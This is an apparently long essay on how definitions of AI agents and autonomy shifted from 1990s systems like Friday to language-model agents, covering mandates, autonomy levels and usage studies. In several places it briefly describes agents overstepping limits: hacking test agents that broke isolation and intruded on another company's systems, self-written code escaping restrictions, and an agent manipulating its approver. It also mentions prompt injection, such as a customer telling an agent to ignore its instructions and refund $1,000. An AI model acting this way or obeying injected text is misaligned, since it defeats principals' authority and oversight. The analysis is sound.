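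To test the method outside their office, Scerri and colleagues generated random teams of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers. The best strategy included more than one transfer of control in 70 per cent of cases. When waiting did little harm, it was usually enough to hand the decision to the best judge. When the harm from waiting rose fast, the best plan was usually to give that judge a brief chance to decide and then act. Longer sequences of transfers were most useful between these two extremes. The 70 per cent figure depends on how the researchers generated the teams, including their assumption that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, so it does not show how common such cases are in real offices.

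A related experiment varied the penalty for rearranging a meeting. Friday asked its user most often when the penalty was moderate. When it was small, a mistake did little harm, and when it was very large, it was clear that Friday should leave the meeting alone. The right amount of autonomy for a decision therefore need not fall steadily as the stakes rise. In the auctions, where conditions hardly varied, three lines of code that gave the team leader time to choose and then closed the auction worked about as well as the full model.

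The users exchanged very few emails about delayed meetings, and they ordered lunch through Friday so often that the owner of a local Subway restaurant talked of marketing to computers. They also felt they had less privacy because their locations were on the web, and they worried about the security of their credit card numbers. Some began to arrive a minute or two early so that their agents would not decide they were late and postpone the meeting. Lanier had worried about people adapting to agents in this way, though mainly about changes in their tastes.

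## 2022 to 2026: How agents built on language models are defined

Friday could choose among actions in 2,800 situations for a single meeting, but only because researchers had listed the situations beforehand. It could not take on an unrelated task, such as booking a train. Large language models removed much of this preparation, because they can interpret requests in ordinary language and work in many fields without a hand-written description of each. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) dates the change to 2022 and 2023 and credits four systems with setting the pattern. ReAct alternated reasoning with actions, so that each result could change the plan. Toolformer learned to use software tools instead of following a script. Reflexion criticised its own attempts and tried again, and Voyager built up a library of skills it had written.

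### The loop

A language-model agent repeats a short cycle. Suppose a traveller wants to reach Lisbon by noon on Monday for under £300:

1. The traveller types the request. The surrounding program passes it to the model, together with the developer's instructions and a list of tools, such as a flight search and a payment service.
2. The model chooses an action. It writes the name of a tool and the details the tool needs, for example a search for flights from London on Monday morning.
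3. Ordinary code runs the search, since the model itself only produces text.
4. The code adds the result to the record. The direct flight costs £340, and one through Madrid costs £270 and lands at 11.20.
5. The model reads the longer record and chooses again. It might check the connection in Madrid, try another airport or ask the traveller a question.
6. The cycle ends when the model gives an answer without calling a tool, or when the code stops it, for example after an error or a maximum number of rounds.

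In older software, a programmer wrote the rules for steps 2 and 5. The table shows which choices have moved to the model in a typical design.

| Choice | Program written by hand | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the request means | The programmer, by providing a form to fill in | The model |
| Which step comes next | The programmer | The model |
| What to do when a step fails | The programmer, for failures foreseen | The model |
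| When the task is finished | The programmer | The model, up to a limit in the code |
| Which tools exist | The programmer | The programmer |
| Which actions need approval | The programmer | The programmer or the user |

The model's tendency to consider a flight through Madrid comes from training on large amounts of text and other data. It is hard to classify under Russell and Norvig's idea of autonomy, because no designer wrote the knowledge down, but the agent did not gain it from its own experience of booking flights either. Voyager came closer to their standard, because it learned skills while playing Minecraft and reused them later.

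### What the companies mean by "agent"

The AI company Anthropic found that some of its customers used "agent" for systems that work independently for long periods, and others for systems that follow a fixed sequence. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024) calls both kinds "agentic systems". It reserves "agent" for systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", and uses "workflow" for those in which code sets the path in advance. A program that always writes an advertisement and then translates it is a workflow. A program that repairs software may be an agent, because nobody can predict which files it will have to change. In a note of the same title, Willison praised Anthropic's post for giving a definition and keeping to it. He complained that most people who talk about agents seem to assume that everyone else shares their definition.

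Under Anthropic's definition, an agent decides how to do its task, but the definition includes no principal, meaning someone the agent acts for. A user appears only in the description that follows. There, the agent starts with a command from a user or a conversation with one, works independently once the task is clear, and may return to the user for information or a judgement.

LangChain, a company that sells tools for building agents, defines an agent more technically, as a system that uses a language model "to decide the control flow of an application", meaning which step the program takes next (Ou, 2026, *What is an AI agent?*). An earlier LangChain post, *What is an agent?*, used almost the same words, and its writer admitted that the definition was not perfect.

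Ou treats autonomy as a matter of degree. It depends on who decides the output of each step, which step comes next and what steps are available. Her six levels, from lowest to highest, are hand-written logic, a single model call, a chain of calls, a router that picks a branch, a "state machine", and an agent like Voyager, which builds and remembers its own tools. She compares the scale to the levels of driver assistance in cars, where engineers discuss which level they are selling instead of arguing about what is "really" self-driving.

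An engineer can apply LangChain's definition by reading the code, which is an advantage over definitions that depend on beliefs or motivations. But the definition concerns only how the program works internally, so it covers a model that decides the control flow of a computer virus as well as one that books a holiday for a customer.

OpenAI's definitions again include the person the agent serves. *New tools for building agents* (2025) describes agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks "on behalf of users", and *A practical guide to building agents* uses the phrase "on your behalf". The guide excludes simple chatbots and other applications in which the model does not control the work. An agent as the guide describes it also stays within "clearly defined guardrails" and, if it fails, can stop and return control to the user. Such an agent comes close to a delegate who has a mandate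 from a principal and whose principal can take the task back.

It is less clear who "you" refers to. In one of the guide's examples, a customer tells a company's agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000, a request the guardrails are meant to block. The customer is the user, but the agent works for the company, just as an estate agent talks to buyers on the seller's behalf. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* defines an agent as a system that pursues a goal independently "within guardrails set by humans", without mentioning whom the agent serves.

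*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command for OpenAI's models that includes the company's published rules and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI writes that benefiting humanity is its own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". In other words, OpenAI wants its models to have wide discretion over means but not to choose that larger goal for themselves.

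An earlier definition from OpenAI did not require an agent to have a principal. In 2023 Shavit and colleagues proposed measuring a system's "agenticness", which Bent reports is the degree to which it can adaptably achieve "complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". They divided this into goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. None of the four depends on whether the system works for its user, for an advertiser or for nobody.

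The table applies the five questions to the three companies' current accounts, including the explanations that accompany the definitions.

| | Anthropic | LangChain | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The user | Not stated | The user |
| Who chooses the means? | The model | The model, to varying degrees | The model, within guardrails |
| Who starts the action? | The user, with a command or conversation | Not stated | The user, with a request |
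| Who can stop it? | The code, after a set number of rounds | A person, where the developer has added a pause for approval | The agent itself, or the code at a set limit |
| Who answers for the result? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### Ability and permission

Bent thinks the word "agent" has become too vague for researchers to compare their systems or explain them to lawmakers. Bent cites, for example, two papers about "agents" from the same conference. One connects several language models to make medical decisions, and the other trains agents by trial and error to play hide and seek.

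Bent's remedy begins with three minimum criteria. A system must change its environment in a lasting, measurable way. It must pursue goals through several planned steps and adapt them to circumstances. It must keep a representation of the state of its environment from one interaction to the next. A plain thermostat fails because it changes the room's temperature but plans nothing. A basic chatbot fails too, since it produces text but does not otherwise act on the world.

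Systems that pass then receive a rating of threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions:

- *Environmental interaction* runs from a robot arm that picks up known parts to a household robot that combines utensils to cook.
- *Goal-directed behaviour* runs from managing one warehouse's stock to forming abstract aims, such as teaching a pupil to think critically.
- *Temporal coherence* is the ability to keep track of things over time. A smart heating system that remembers recent preferences is at the threshold.
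- *Learning and adaptation* runs from occasional retraining to continuous learning that carries over to new places.
- *Autonomy* is the ability to work without constant guidance, especially when something goes wrong.

This scheme separates learning from autonomy, whereas Russell and Norvig had treated them as almost the same thing. Its five ratings are also more informative than a single score. However, the ratings are judgements, and Bent presents the worked examples as illustrations, not measurements.

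Two of those examples expose a problem with the autonomy rating, which combines limits on an agent's abilities with limits set by its user. Bent puts a standard robot vacuum cleaner and a personal assistant that books travel and makes phone calls at the same intermediate level. Bent rates the assistant no higher, partly because it has trouble with novel situations and partly because it asks its user to confirm significant decisions. If the user dropped the confirmation requirement, the assistant's rating might rise even though its abilities had not changed.

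Bent also describes a 2024 proposal by Whitt that separates the two. Whitt uses OpenAI's term "agenticity" for what a system can achieve without much supervision. He adds "agentiality", the degree to which a system is "actually authorized to ably represent the end user", and calls it a measure of relationship. A shopping agent that secretly favours shops that pay its maker may have high agenticity and very little agentiality. By contrast, the proxy that translated requests for a network manager in 1989 had little ability but clear authority to act.

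Whitt's distinction restores the idea of acting for someone, which researchers dropped from their definitions in the 1990s. A system does not become anyone's representative by getting better at tasks. But Whitt's word "ably" makes ability part of the measure of authorisation again, so a clumsy assistant with a signed mandate could score about the same as a brilliant one with a vague mandate. Bent's broader concern is that people working on public policy have already cited Whitt's terms, and lawmakers may end up relying on incomplete definitions while researchers still disagree.

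### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". They consider it a decision for the developer, separate from what the agent can do. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only do arithmetic has a lot if it runs all day without supervision.

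To show this, they give the same agent the same request at every level. The agent can browse the web and write code and documents, and the user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

| Level | Role of the user | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms and summarises reports on request | Plans and directs all the work |
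| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share | Edits the plan, divides the work and takes over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for preferences and expertise | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a signature | Approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report | Reads the log and, in an emergency, switches the agent off |

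Sheridan and Verplank described their ten levels mainly by what the computer does. Naming each level after the user's role makes it easier to see what the user still has to do, and Feng and colleagues use the roles to find weak points. At level 4, for example, a bored user may approve everything without reading it. An agent whose aims conflict with the user's could exploit this by gradually persuading the user to accept riskier actions.

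They see few reasons to build agents at level 5, where small errors can accumulate over many steps with nobody to correct them. Such an agent might make sense for a task so complex that a person's interventions would make the result worse, or for work inside a closed simulation, where mistakes cannot affect the outside world.

At the higher levels defined by Feng and colleagues, the agent asks the user fewer questions and the user has fewer powers, although a designer could change either without the other. No level describes an agent that, like the undersea manipulator SUPERMAN, can work without help but always lets the user take over. At Level 5, therefore, the user loses authority as well as the agent doing more work unattended.

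Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates* as a use for the levels. A developer would submit an agent to an outside body with an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The body would run its own tests and issue a certificate for that combination of model, tools and environment. A new tool could invalidate the certificate, because it might give the agent new reasons to seek approval. Other developers could consult certificates when combining agents, to avoid, for example, a group of only level 1 agents, which would do nothing until someone gave an order.

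A certificate of an agent's autonomy level would be of little use in judging its danger without more information. Feng and colleagues make this point about safety tests that check whether an agent can earn money on its own. If one agent succeeds alone and another succeeds as soon as a user clicks "approve", they pose similar risks even though their autonomy levels differ.

Their suggested test is harder to defend. The agent first attempts tasks without help. If its success rate is high enough, it is at level 5. If not, the testers add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it succeeds. This measures how much help the agent needs, which depends on its ability, whereas Feng and colleagues want to measure how the developer designed it to behave. An incompetent agent that never consults anybody could therefore receive a low level, although it would act alone in practice. The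 outside body's other checks might catch such an agent, because the autonomy case must also show how it interacts with users.

### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks systems by how much of the program's behaviour a model controls. The paper comes from researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

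| Level | What the model controls | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Only the text it produces | Everything the program does |
| Router | When a function runs | How each function works |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including the details passed to it | What functions run |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how | What functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, by writing and running new code | Nothing |

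They gathered statements about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news articles, and sorted the benefits and harms under 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and equity. Some risks, such as false statements by the underlying model, are present at every level of autonomy, while others increase with it. For example, an agent with access to a bank account makes buying things more convenient but can also empty the account. An attacker who hijacks an agent gains whatever access its user gave it, and a mistake at one step can spoil all the later ones.

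Mitchell and colleagues' strongest argument concerns security. At the four lower levels, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, prevent it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code may get around such restrictions in ways no developer foresaw. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported over 2,000 approaching Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

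The paper discusses two replies from people who want fully autonomous agents. One is that building complete agents may help scientists understand human intelligence. The other is that artificial general intelligence, which several companies are trying to build, might need full autonomy. Its supporters expect it to help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over such a system.

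That answer is persuasive for systems that can do serious harm, but the evidence for the ranking is qualitative. The paper does not compare accident rates across levels of autonomy. Its claim to find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy also goes further than its own analysis, in which agents become more helpful with every level.

The definition also has two versions. In the text, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", but in the ranking it only has to write and run new code. Many programming agents routinely do that. Ou describes a LangChain product that runs such code in isolated environments, where an agent would be fully autonomous according to the ranking but not the text. If it also needed a person's approval before each run, Feng and colleagues would put it no higher than level 4. The version that mentions constraints is better because the danger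 of self-written code is that it may remove the limits people have set.

### Autonomy as the absence of a mandate

Ferreira, of the company Wyrde AI, defines autonomy by authority alone. He uses "mandate" for a record of what an agent may do on a principal's behalf. The principal creates the mandate and can revoke it. Ferreira calls an agent *delegated* if a mandate is in force and *autonomous* if none is. He writes the mandate at time t as J_t, so an agent is autonomous when J_t = ∅.

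Whether a system is an agent is a separate question. Ferreira says an agent must have lasting intentions, perceive its situation, judge what matters in it, choose its behaviour within constraints, and adjust in light of the results. A thermostat does not meet these requirements, but its temperature setting is still a small mandate, because the householder chose it and can change it. Ferreira therefore calls the thermostat a delegated system, not a delegated agent.

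A self-driving car shows how unusual Ferreira's definition is. If the owner asks for a trip to the airport, the car chooses the route, changes lanes and parks without help. It runs unattended and has considerable discretion over how to get there. Most people would call it autonomous, but Ferreira calls it delegated because the owner chose the destination and can override the trip. In his terms, the car is "operationally self-sufficient", a property he treats as separate from autonomy.

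Now suppose the owner tells the car to earn fares and pay for its own repairs, and permanently gives up the right to direct it. The car becomes autonomous, even though its goals came from a person and the owner still has legal title and an off switch. Ferreira distinguishes the power to shut an agent down from the authority to decide what it should do. For example, a company might run the computers an agent works on, while the mandate belongs to a customer.

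A harder case is a car whose override fails on the motorway. The owner still has the authority to redirect it but cannot use that authority. The car still seems to be delegated under Ferreira's definition, because nobody has withdrawn or given up the mandate, yet the passenger is in the same danger as in a car under no one's authority. His definition of autonomy does not address this danger, but he separately requires every agent, whatever its form, to have an identifiable owner with an effective means of shutting it down.

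Under Ferreira's rule, an agent with a principal is not autonomous, however many decisions it makes. This conflicts with Falcone and Castelfranchi's view that a contractor becomes more autonomous as its client delegates more decisions. Luck and d'Inverno would call an estate agent autonomous because he has motives of his own, but Ferreira would classify him as delegated for as long as the owner can dismiss him. Feng and colleagues call their level 5 agent fully autonomous, but it too is delegated under Ferreira's rule if the user can still cancel the task.

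The rule is close to the literal meaning of autonomy, self-law, and it draws attention to whether the agent was supposed to answer to anybody, which matters when something goes wrong. But it is a poor guide to how closely a person needs to watch the agent. For example, a buyer told only that a self-driving car was "not autonomous" might reasonably expect to have to steer it.

### Starting without a command

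Most language-model agents start when a person or another program prompts them. Ferreira focuses instead on assistants that stay with a person all day and must decide for themselves whether to act. In his example, an assistant receives a critical warning from a system at work, several family messages about a school event, and an alert that its user has not moved for hours. It should probably report the warning at once, hold the health alert until a pause, and summarise the messages later. A message saying that a child was on the way to hospital would come first.

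He describes this decision with a threshold, as Horvitz had for LookOut. The assistant considers acting when its readiness exceeds a level that rises with how disruptive an interruption would be and how risky the action is, and falls when the matter is urgent. It must then decide whether to act or wait. Unlike Horvitz, he gives no formula for calculating the threshold. He notes that a sender could abuse it by falsely claiming that a message is urgent, which may push the assistant into acting.

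Such an assistant would count as delegated as long as its user could revoke the general mandate, even if it started every action itself. Ferreira calls it *symbiotic* if the mandate continues from task to task and the assistant keeps following its user's situation and adapts to that user within agreed limits.

### Whose instructions count

An assistant that reads email and web pages will encounter many sentences that look like orders. A language model receives both its principal's request and a stranger's message as text. The customer who asked for a $1,000 refund relied on this, and so do people who hide instructions in a web page for any agent that reads it.

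Ferreira proposes authenticating the source. A sentence is an instruction only if it comes from somebody with authority over the agent, tells the agent to act and calls for action now. The system must verify the sender rather than infer who it is from the wording. Any other sentence is evidence about the world. If the traveller's agent receives an email demanding an urgent transfer of money, it should treat this as a sign of possible fraud, however official the email sounds. Recipients of the 1977 office emails had to trust that Irving had asked Davis to handle his mail, but an agent that spends money needs firmer proof of authority.

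Authority also has to survive being passed on. A travel agent program might hand the flight search to a second program, as Chris's Telescript agent created another before it came home. Ferreira requires that whatever the second program may do must lie within what the first one granted:

permitted(second) ⊆ granted(first to second)

If the traveller allows £300 for the flight and the first program allows the second £250, the second program may not pay £260, even though that is within the traveller's limit. If the traveller's employer also forbids business class, both limits apply. No program can pass on more authority than it was given. These rules determine what each program may do, but not who is liable when one disobeys. Kolt took up that question, among others.

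To measure how well a delegate has served its mandate, Ferreira defines *agency loss* as the difference between two values:

loss = value of the best permitted action − value of the action chosen

Both values are judged against the mandate. Suppose a direct flight at £280 is worth 10 to the traveller and one with two stops at £260 is worth 6. Booking the flight with two stops causes a loss of 4. Booking an excellent flight at £310 breaks the limit, and Ferreira records this separately as a violation so that a good result cannot offset it. Doing more than the task needs also counts against the agent if it leaves changes or costs that nobody authorised. Falcone and Castelfranchi had treated such extra help as often welcome.

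The calculation requires an evaluator who knows what the principal would have preferred. Ferreira suggests that a test could supply this information and that the principal's corrections could substitute for it in ordinary use. His paper is entirely theoretical, so it gives no evidence that a working agent can follow these rules. The rule about authority is easier to enforce than the one about preferences, because ordinary code can block a payment over £250 whatever the model outputs.

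### Delegates outside their limits

Agents can go beyond what their principal authorised even when it is clear who the principal is. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They had exchanged messages although they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

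The company keeps the authority to stop the agent, but it cannot use that authority on behaviour it does not know about. As Ferreira points out, a principal observes only a record of what an agent did, never the agent's internal state directly, and the two can differ.

He therefore argues that a compromised or misconfigured agent cannot be the only judge of its own limits. Some controls, such as permission boundaries, approval steps and a way to revoke the mandate, must sit outside the agent, where it cannot bypass them. In the example, ordinary code would block connections from the practice network to the outside world, however good the agent's reasons seemed.

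## What the record shows about where decisions are made

Several companies now define an agent as a system in which a model directs the work, whereas most definitions from the 1990s did not say what kind of mechanism chose the next step. The change in definitions alone doesn't show that decisions are made in a different place, because people can redefine a word without changing what they build. Better evidence comes from how researchers use the word in running text, how much people delegate to their agents in practice, and how systems from different periods would do the same job.

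### How researchers write about agents

*From tool to partner*, a 2026 study in the journal *Terminology*, follows the term "AI agent" through Springer Nature texts from 1970 to 2026. It treats the term as part of a typical event in which one thing acts on another in some setting. Software extracted the verbs and roles that recur around the term in each of four periods. The study labels the three main patterns in each period with pairs of words.

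| Period | Theme | Main patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–2000 | Perceiving and acting | send–path, modify–control, orient–interaction |
| 2001–2010 | Formal models and social settings | create–game, play–user, provide–agents |
| 2011–2020 | Integration into applications | design–task, develop–user, understand–enterprise |
| 2021–2026 | Ethics, autonomy and alignment | provide–application, learn–capability, base–process |

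The study concludes that the concept drifted from a bounded, rule-following tool to a "socially situated partner". Safety and governance also became part of its meaning, and the study warns that presenting programs as partners carries ethical risks.

The patterns "create–game" and "play–user" suggest that many of the texts from 2001 to 2010 came from research on computer games, so part of the drift may reflect which fields were publishing about agents. The starting point is also debatable, since by the mid-1990s many researchers considered autonomy essential to an agent. A partner shares the work and so is not the same as a delegate, and neither word is evidence of who chose a particular flight.

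### From platform to data to model

*From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2026) counts publications instead. The researchers searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly works, for terms typical of three generations of research, and divided each year's count by the total number of computer science works that year. Their figures run to May 2026.

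| Generation | Search terms | Peak per 100,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent systems | "FIPA ACL" (a standard for messages between agents) or "agent communication language" | 43.6 in 2003 |
| Semantic Web | "semantic web service" | 142.5 in 2008 |
| Language-model agents | "agentic AI" | 272.7 in 2025; 806.6 in January to May 2026 |

Petrova and colleagues look for peaks only from 2002 onwards, because the catalogue lacks many earlier conference papers. Other search terms for language-model agents gave between 680 and 1,444 per 100,000 in 2026, so the recent surge doesn't depend on one phrase. The comparison between generations is weaker, because "FIPA ACL" names one technical standard, while "agentic AI" fits a large share of current work on language models. The counts show how quickly a label spread, but they don't measure who makes the decisions.

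The survey's main claim is that interpretation moved from the platform to the data and then to the model. Suppose a program needs a taxi to the airport. On an agent platform from around the year 2000, the taxi firm's agent would register in the platform's directory, and the program would send it a message marked "request", whose meaning the standard defined. On the Semantic Web, the firm would label its page so that a program could identify 35 as a price in pounds and the airport as a destination. A language model can read "Airport runs from £35" without such labels.

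The platforms fitted badly with the web, labelling data was expensive and earned little, and nobody can prove that a model has understood a description as its writer meant it. The move was also incomplete. In 2016 over 31 per cent of web pages carried labels from a shared vocabulary called Schema.org, and some current systems combine such labels with a language model.

This history is persuasive about interpretation, but interpreting an offer is different from deciding whether to accept it. A model may read fifty taxi firms' pages, give the traveller a list and leave the traveller to decide. A program without a language model may book the cheapest taxi from perfectly labelled data, following a rule its programmer chose years earlier. Petrova and colleagues blur the difference by defining the "locus of intelligence" as the place where reasoning, planning and decision-making all happen. For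 the Semantic Web, they put it in the data. Labelled data can make a decision easier, but a person or a program still has to make it.

When a request is vague, interpreting it means making a decision. A program told to get somebody to the airport "in good time" must choose a time, and the traveller may never notice that there was a choice. An older program would usually have made the traveller enter the time.

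### What people leave to their agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines millions of interactions with the company's models, some in Claude Code, its programming agent, and others in software that customers had built. In Claude Code, Anthropic timed each turn from when the agent began work until it finished or asked a question, or the user interrupted it.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests to Anthropic that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. Turn length is only a rough guide to how many decisions an agent makes, because waiting for a slow test adds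 minutes without adding a choice, and a faster model makes the same choices in less time.

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can approve everything in advance. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for people with around 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that people gradually stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble. That is plausible, but people who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it early, leaving more trusting users in the experienced group.

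The agent also returned decisions to users by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35 per cent, was to offer a choice between approaches. In the customers' software, 73 per cent of actions appeared to involve a person in some way. That figure is probably too high, because Anthropic had Claude classify the actions and found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

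Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures decisions more directly. A model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, listed the meaningful decisions in each and attributed them to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

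These are averages for October 2025 to April 2026, so they show where decisions were made in those months, not whether that had changed. A simple share also gives a minor choice as much weight as a major one. The study leaves out sessions that ran without a person in the conversation, where users presumably made fewer of the decisions.

METR measures ability rather than use. It estimates the longest tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic cites an estimate of nearly five hours for its model Claude Opus 4.5, and points out that this describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model runs. In the tests, models work without help from people, and their actions have no real consequences.

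The estimates are uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave the same model 320 minutes, and a correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. By May METR had put a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The estimates also assume a success rate of one half, which is too low for most delegation. A longer horizon means people could hand over longer tasks, but it doesn't show that they do.

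### One trip to the airport

Systems from different periods are easier to compare on a single job, so the table uses McCarthy's example for the Advice Taker, getting from a desk to the airport. General Magic's Telescript agent booked a flight for Chris, and it could also have booked a taxi if a taxi firm had joined the marketplace. Friday, the assistant in the Electric Elves, could not book a taxi, but it could postpone a meeting that kept its user from leaving. For current agents, Petrova and colleagues imagine a conference trip with separate agents for flights, hotels and ground transport. The makers of these three later systems did not describe quite this job, so the table extrapolates from what the systems did or could do.

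| | Advice Taker (design, 1958) | Telescript agent (1995) | Friday (2000) | Language-model agent (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The traveller, with a sentence beginning "want" | The traveller, when sending the agent out | The user, through the calendar, and the researchers, who defined what was good for the team | The traveller, in ordinary language |
| Who chooses the means? | The program, from rules that people have given it | Mostly the programmer, in advance | Friday or the user, from actions that the researchers listed | The model, with tools that the developer provides |
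| Who starts the action? | The traveller | The traveller | Friday, as the meeting approaches | The traveller, with a request or a schedule |
| Who can stop it? | A person, by manual intervention | The computer it is visiting, once the permit runs out | The user, with an answer or a standing rule | The traveller, the developer's code or the company that runs the model |
| Who answers for the result? | Not stated | The "owning authority" named in the agent | Not stated | Unsettled, but usually the traveller or a company |

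The source of an agent's goal has hardly changed in almost seventy years, but the way it chooses the means has changed much more. Somebody would have had to tell the Advice Taker that a person can drive within the county. A current model has learned such facts in training, and it may suggest a train that neither the traveller nor the developer had considered. The comparison is generous to the Advice Taker, though, because McCarthy was describing a program that nobody had yet written.

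### Where the decisions may have gone

Users seem to have handed more of the detailed choices to programs, at least in programming, but there is little evidence that they have given up their goals. Programmers who once wrote every line themselves now leave about 80 per cent of execution decisions to Claude, while users still make most of the planning decisions. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Handing over the details is not new, as Chris did not approve each step of his booking in 1995 either.

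Compared with older software rather than with their users, current agents seem to have shifted decisions from programmers to trained models. Friday's researchers had to list in advance the situations it might face, but nobody does this for a language model. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, doubts that "agentic AI" is a new idea but accepts this difference. He contrasts language models, which can break an arbitrary instruction into steps, with older agents that had only a fixed library of plans.

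The main objection is that people still shape those choices. Developers select the tools and set the limits, and the company that trains the model decides which behaviour to reward. Programmers also already made fewer of the choices in Maes's 1993 agents, which learned from users. The shift was therefore gradual and is incomplete, but it is the best supported of the possible shifts because it is visible in how the systems work.

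Some decisions may have passed from users to the companies that run the services. Feng and colleagues call autonomy a deliberate design decision by developers. Anthropic, for example, chose to have Claude Code ask for approval by default, and it trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. Claude Code also has an automatic mode, which blocks some actions without asking the user. Willison prefers this to constant requests for approval, which people tire of, but notes that the mode would have failed to prevent the action in 11 per cent of the cases he discusses. Anthropic says the model, the user and the product together shape autonomy in practice, and for Claude Code it makes both the model and the product.

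Companies have considerable power over who decides, as General Magic did when it determined what a permit could limit. That is different from making each decision. A company that sets a default does not choose the taxi, and many experienced users change the default. Nobody has measured whether companies have more of this power now than they did in the 1990s.

Alternatively, decisions may not have moved, and different communities may have used one word for different things. The "software agent" that served a console in 1971 had almost nothing in common with the agents in Minsky's *The Society of Mind*. Botti argues that "agentic AI" is usually a new name for what researchers already called intelligent agents or multi-agent systems. He cites IBM's example of a smart home in which an "agentic" system coordinates a thermostat agent, a lighting agent and others. This reading explains much of the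 confusion over definitions, but not why a language-model agent can attempt a job that nobody prepared it for and Friday could not, since that difference does not depend on what either is called.

### Descent and recurrence

If later definitions came from the papers of 1958, one would expect to find citations of those papers, wording borrowed from them, or collaboration with McCarthy or Selfridge. Without such links, a resemblance may be *recurrence*, in which people facing similar problems arrive at similar answers.

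The delegate sense in software assistants traces most clearly to Kay in 1984, whom Maes and Kozierok cited. McCarthy also influenced later definitions, but through his 1979 paper on the mental qualities of machines, which Shoham drew on. That paper deals with when to say that a machine believes something, not with when it acts for somebody. The strongest personal link is Minsky, who was McCarthy's partner on the Advice Taker, worked with Maes and supervised Travers's thesis. He could have passed on ideas in conversation, but the agents in his own book are parts of a mind.

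In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle report that people often credit Pandemonium with introducing the concept of an agent to artificial intelligence. They cite Kay's article and a 2003 work by Lieberman and Selker. The 2003 work adds little independent support, because it appeared 45 years after the symposium and Lieberman had worked in Maes's laboratory, where Kay's article was already known.

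Recent writers usually begin their histories later. *From tool to partner* cites Franklin and Graesser, and Wooldridge and Jennings, but not McCarthy, Selfridge or Kay. The earliest of the 155 references in Petrova and colleagues' survey dates from 1987, but this is weak evidence because they set out to cover the years from 1990. Anthropic defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, and calls this "compatible" with Russell and Norvig's definition. Its researchers therefore knew the textbook, but they may not have taken their definition from it.

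Botti complains that the current enthusiasm overlooks decades of research on agents, and he fears that newcomers will repeat old mistakes. To the extent that he is right, the agents of the 2020s resemble those of the 1990s because newcomers reinvented the idea, since they could not have inherited a definition from work they did not know. As a researcher in the older field, he may overstate how much they have missed.

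The word "agentic" has roots in psychology, which had its own split between actor and delegate. Botti traces the word's popularity to Albert Bandura, who used it in 1986 for people's capacity to act intentionally and control their circumstances. Stanley Milgram had used "agentic state" in 1974 for nearly the opposite, the condition of people who see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes.

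Several later ideas about autonomy also have ancestors outside artificial intelligence:

- *Engineering and control theory.* Sheridan and Verplank developed their ten levels of automation from the remote control of underwater vehicles. The decision processes that Friday used come from mathematical work on control and planning in the 1950s.
- *Economics.* Rosenschein and Genesereth used game theory to describe agents with conflicting goals, Horvitz compared expected utilities, and Kolt applied the theory of principals and agents.
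- *Biology.* Tim Smithers, who worked on robots in the 1990s, drew on the biologist Francisco Varela. Smithers defined autonomy as self-steering behaviour that comes from the system itself and that an observer cannot predict, because it keeps evolving.

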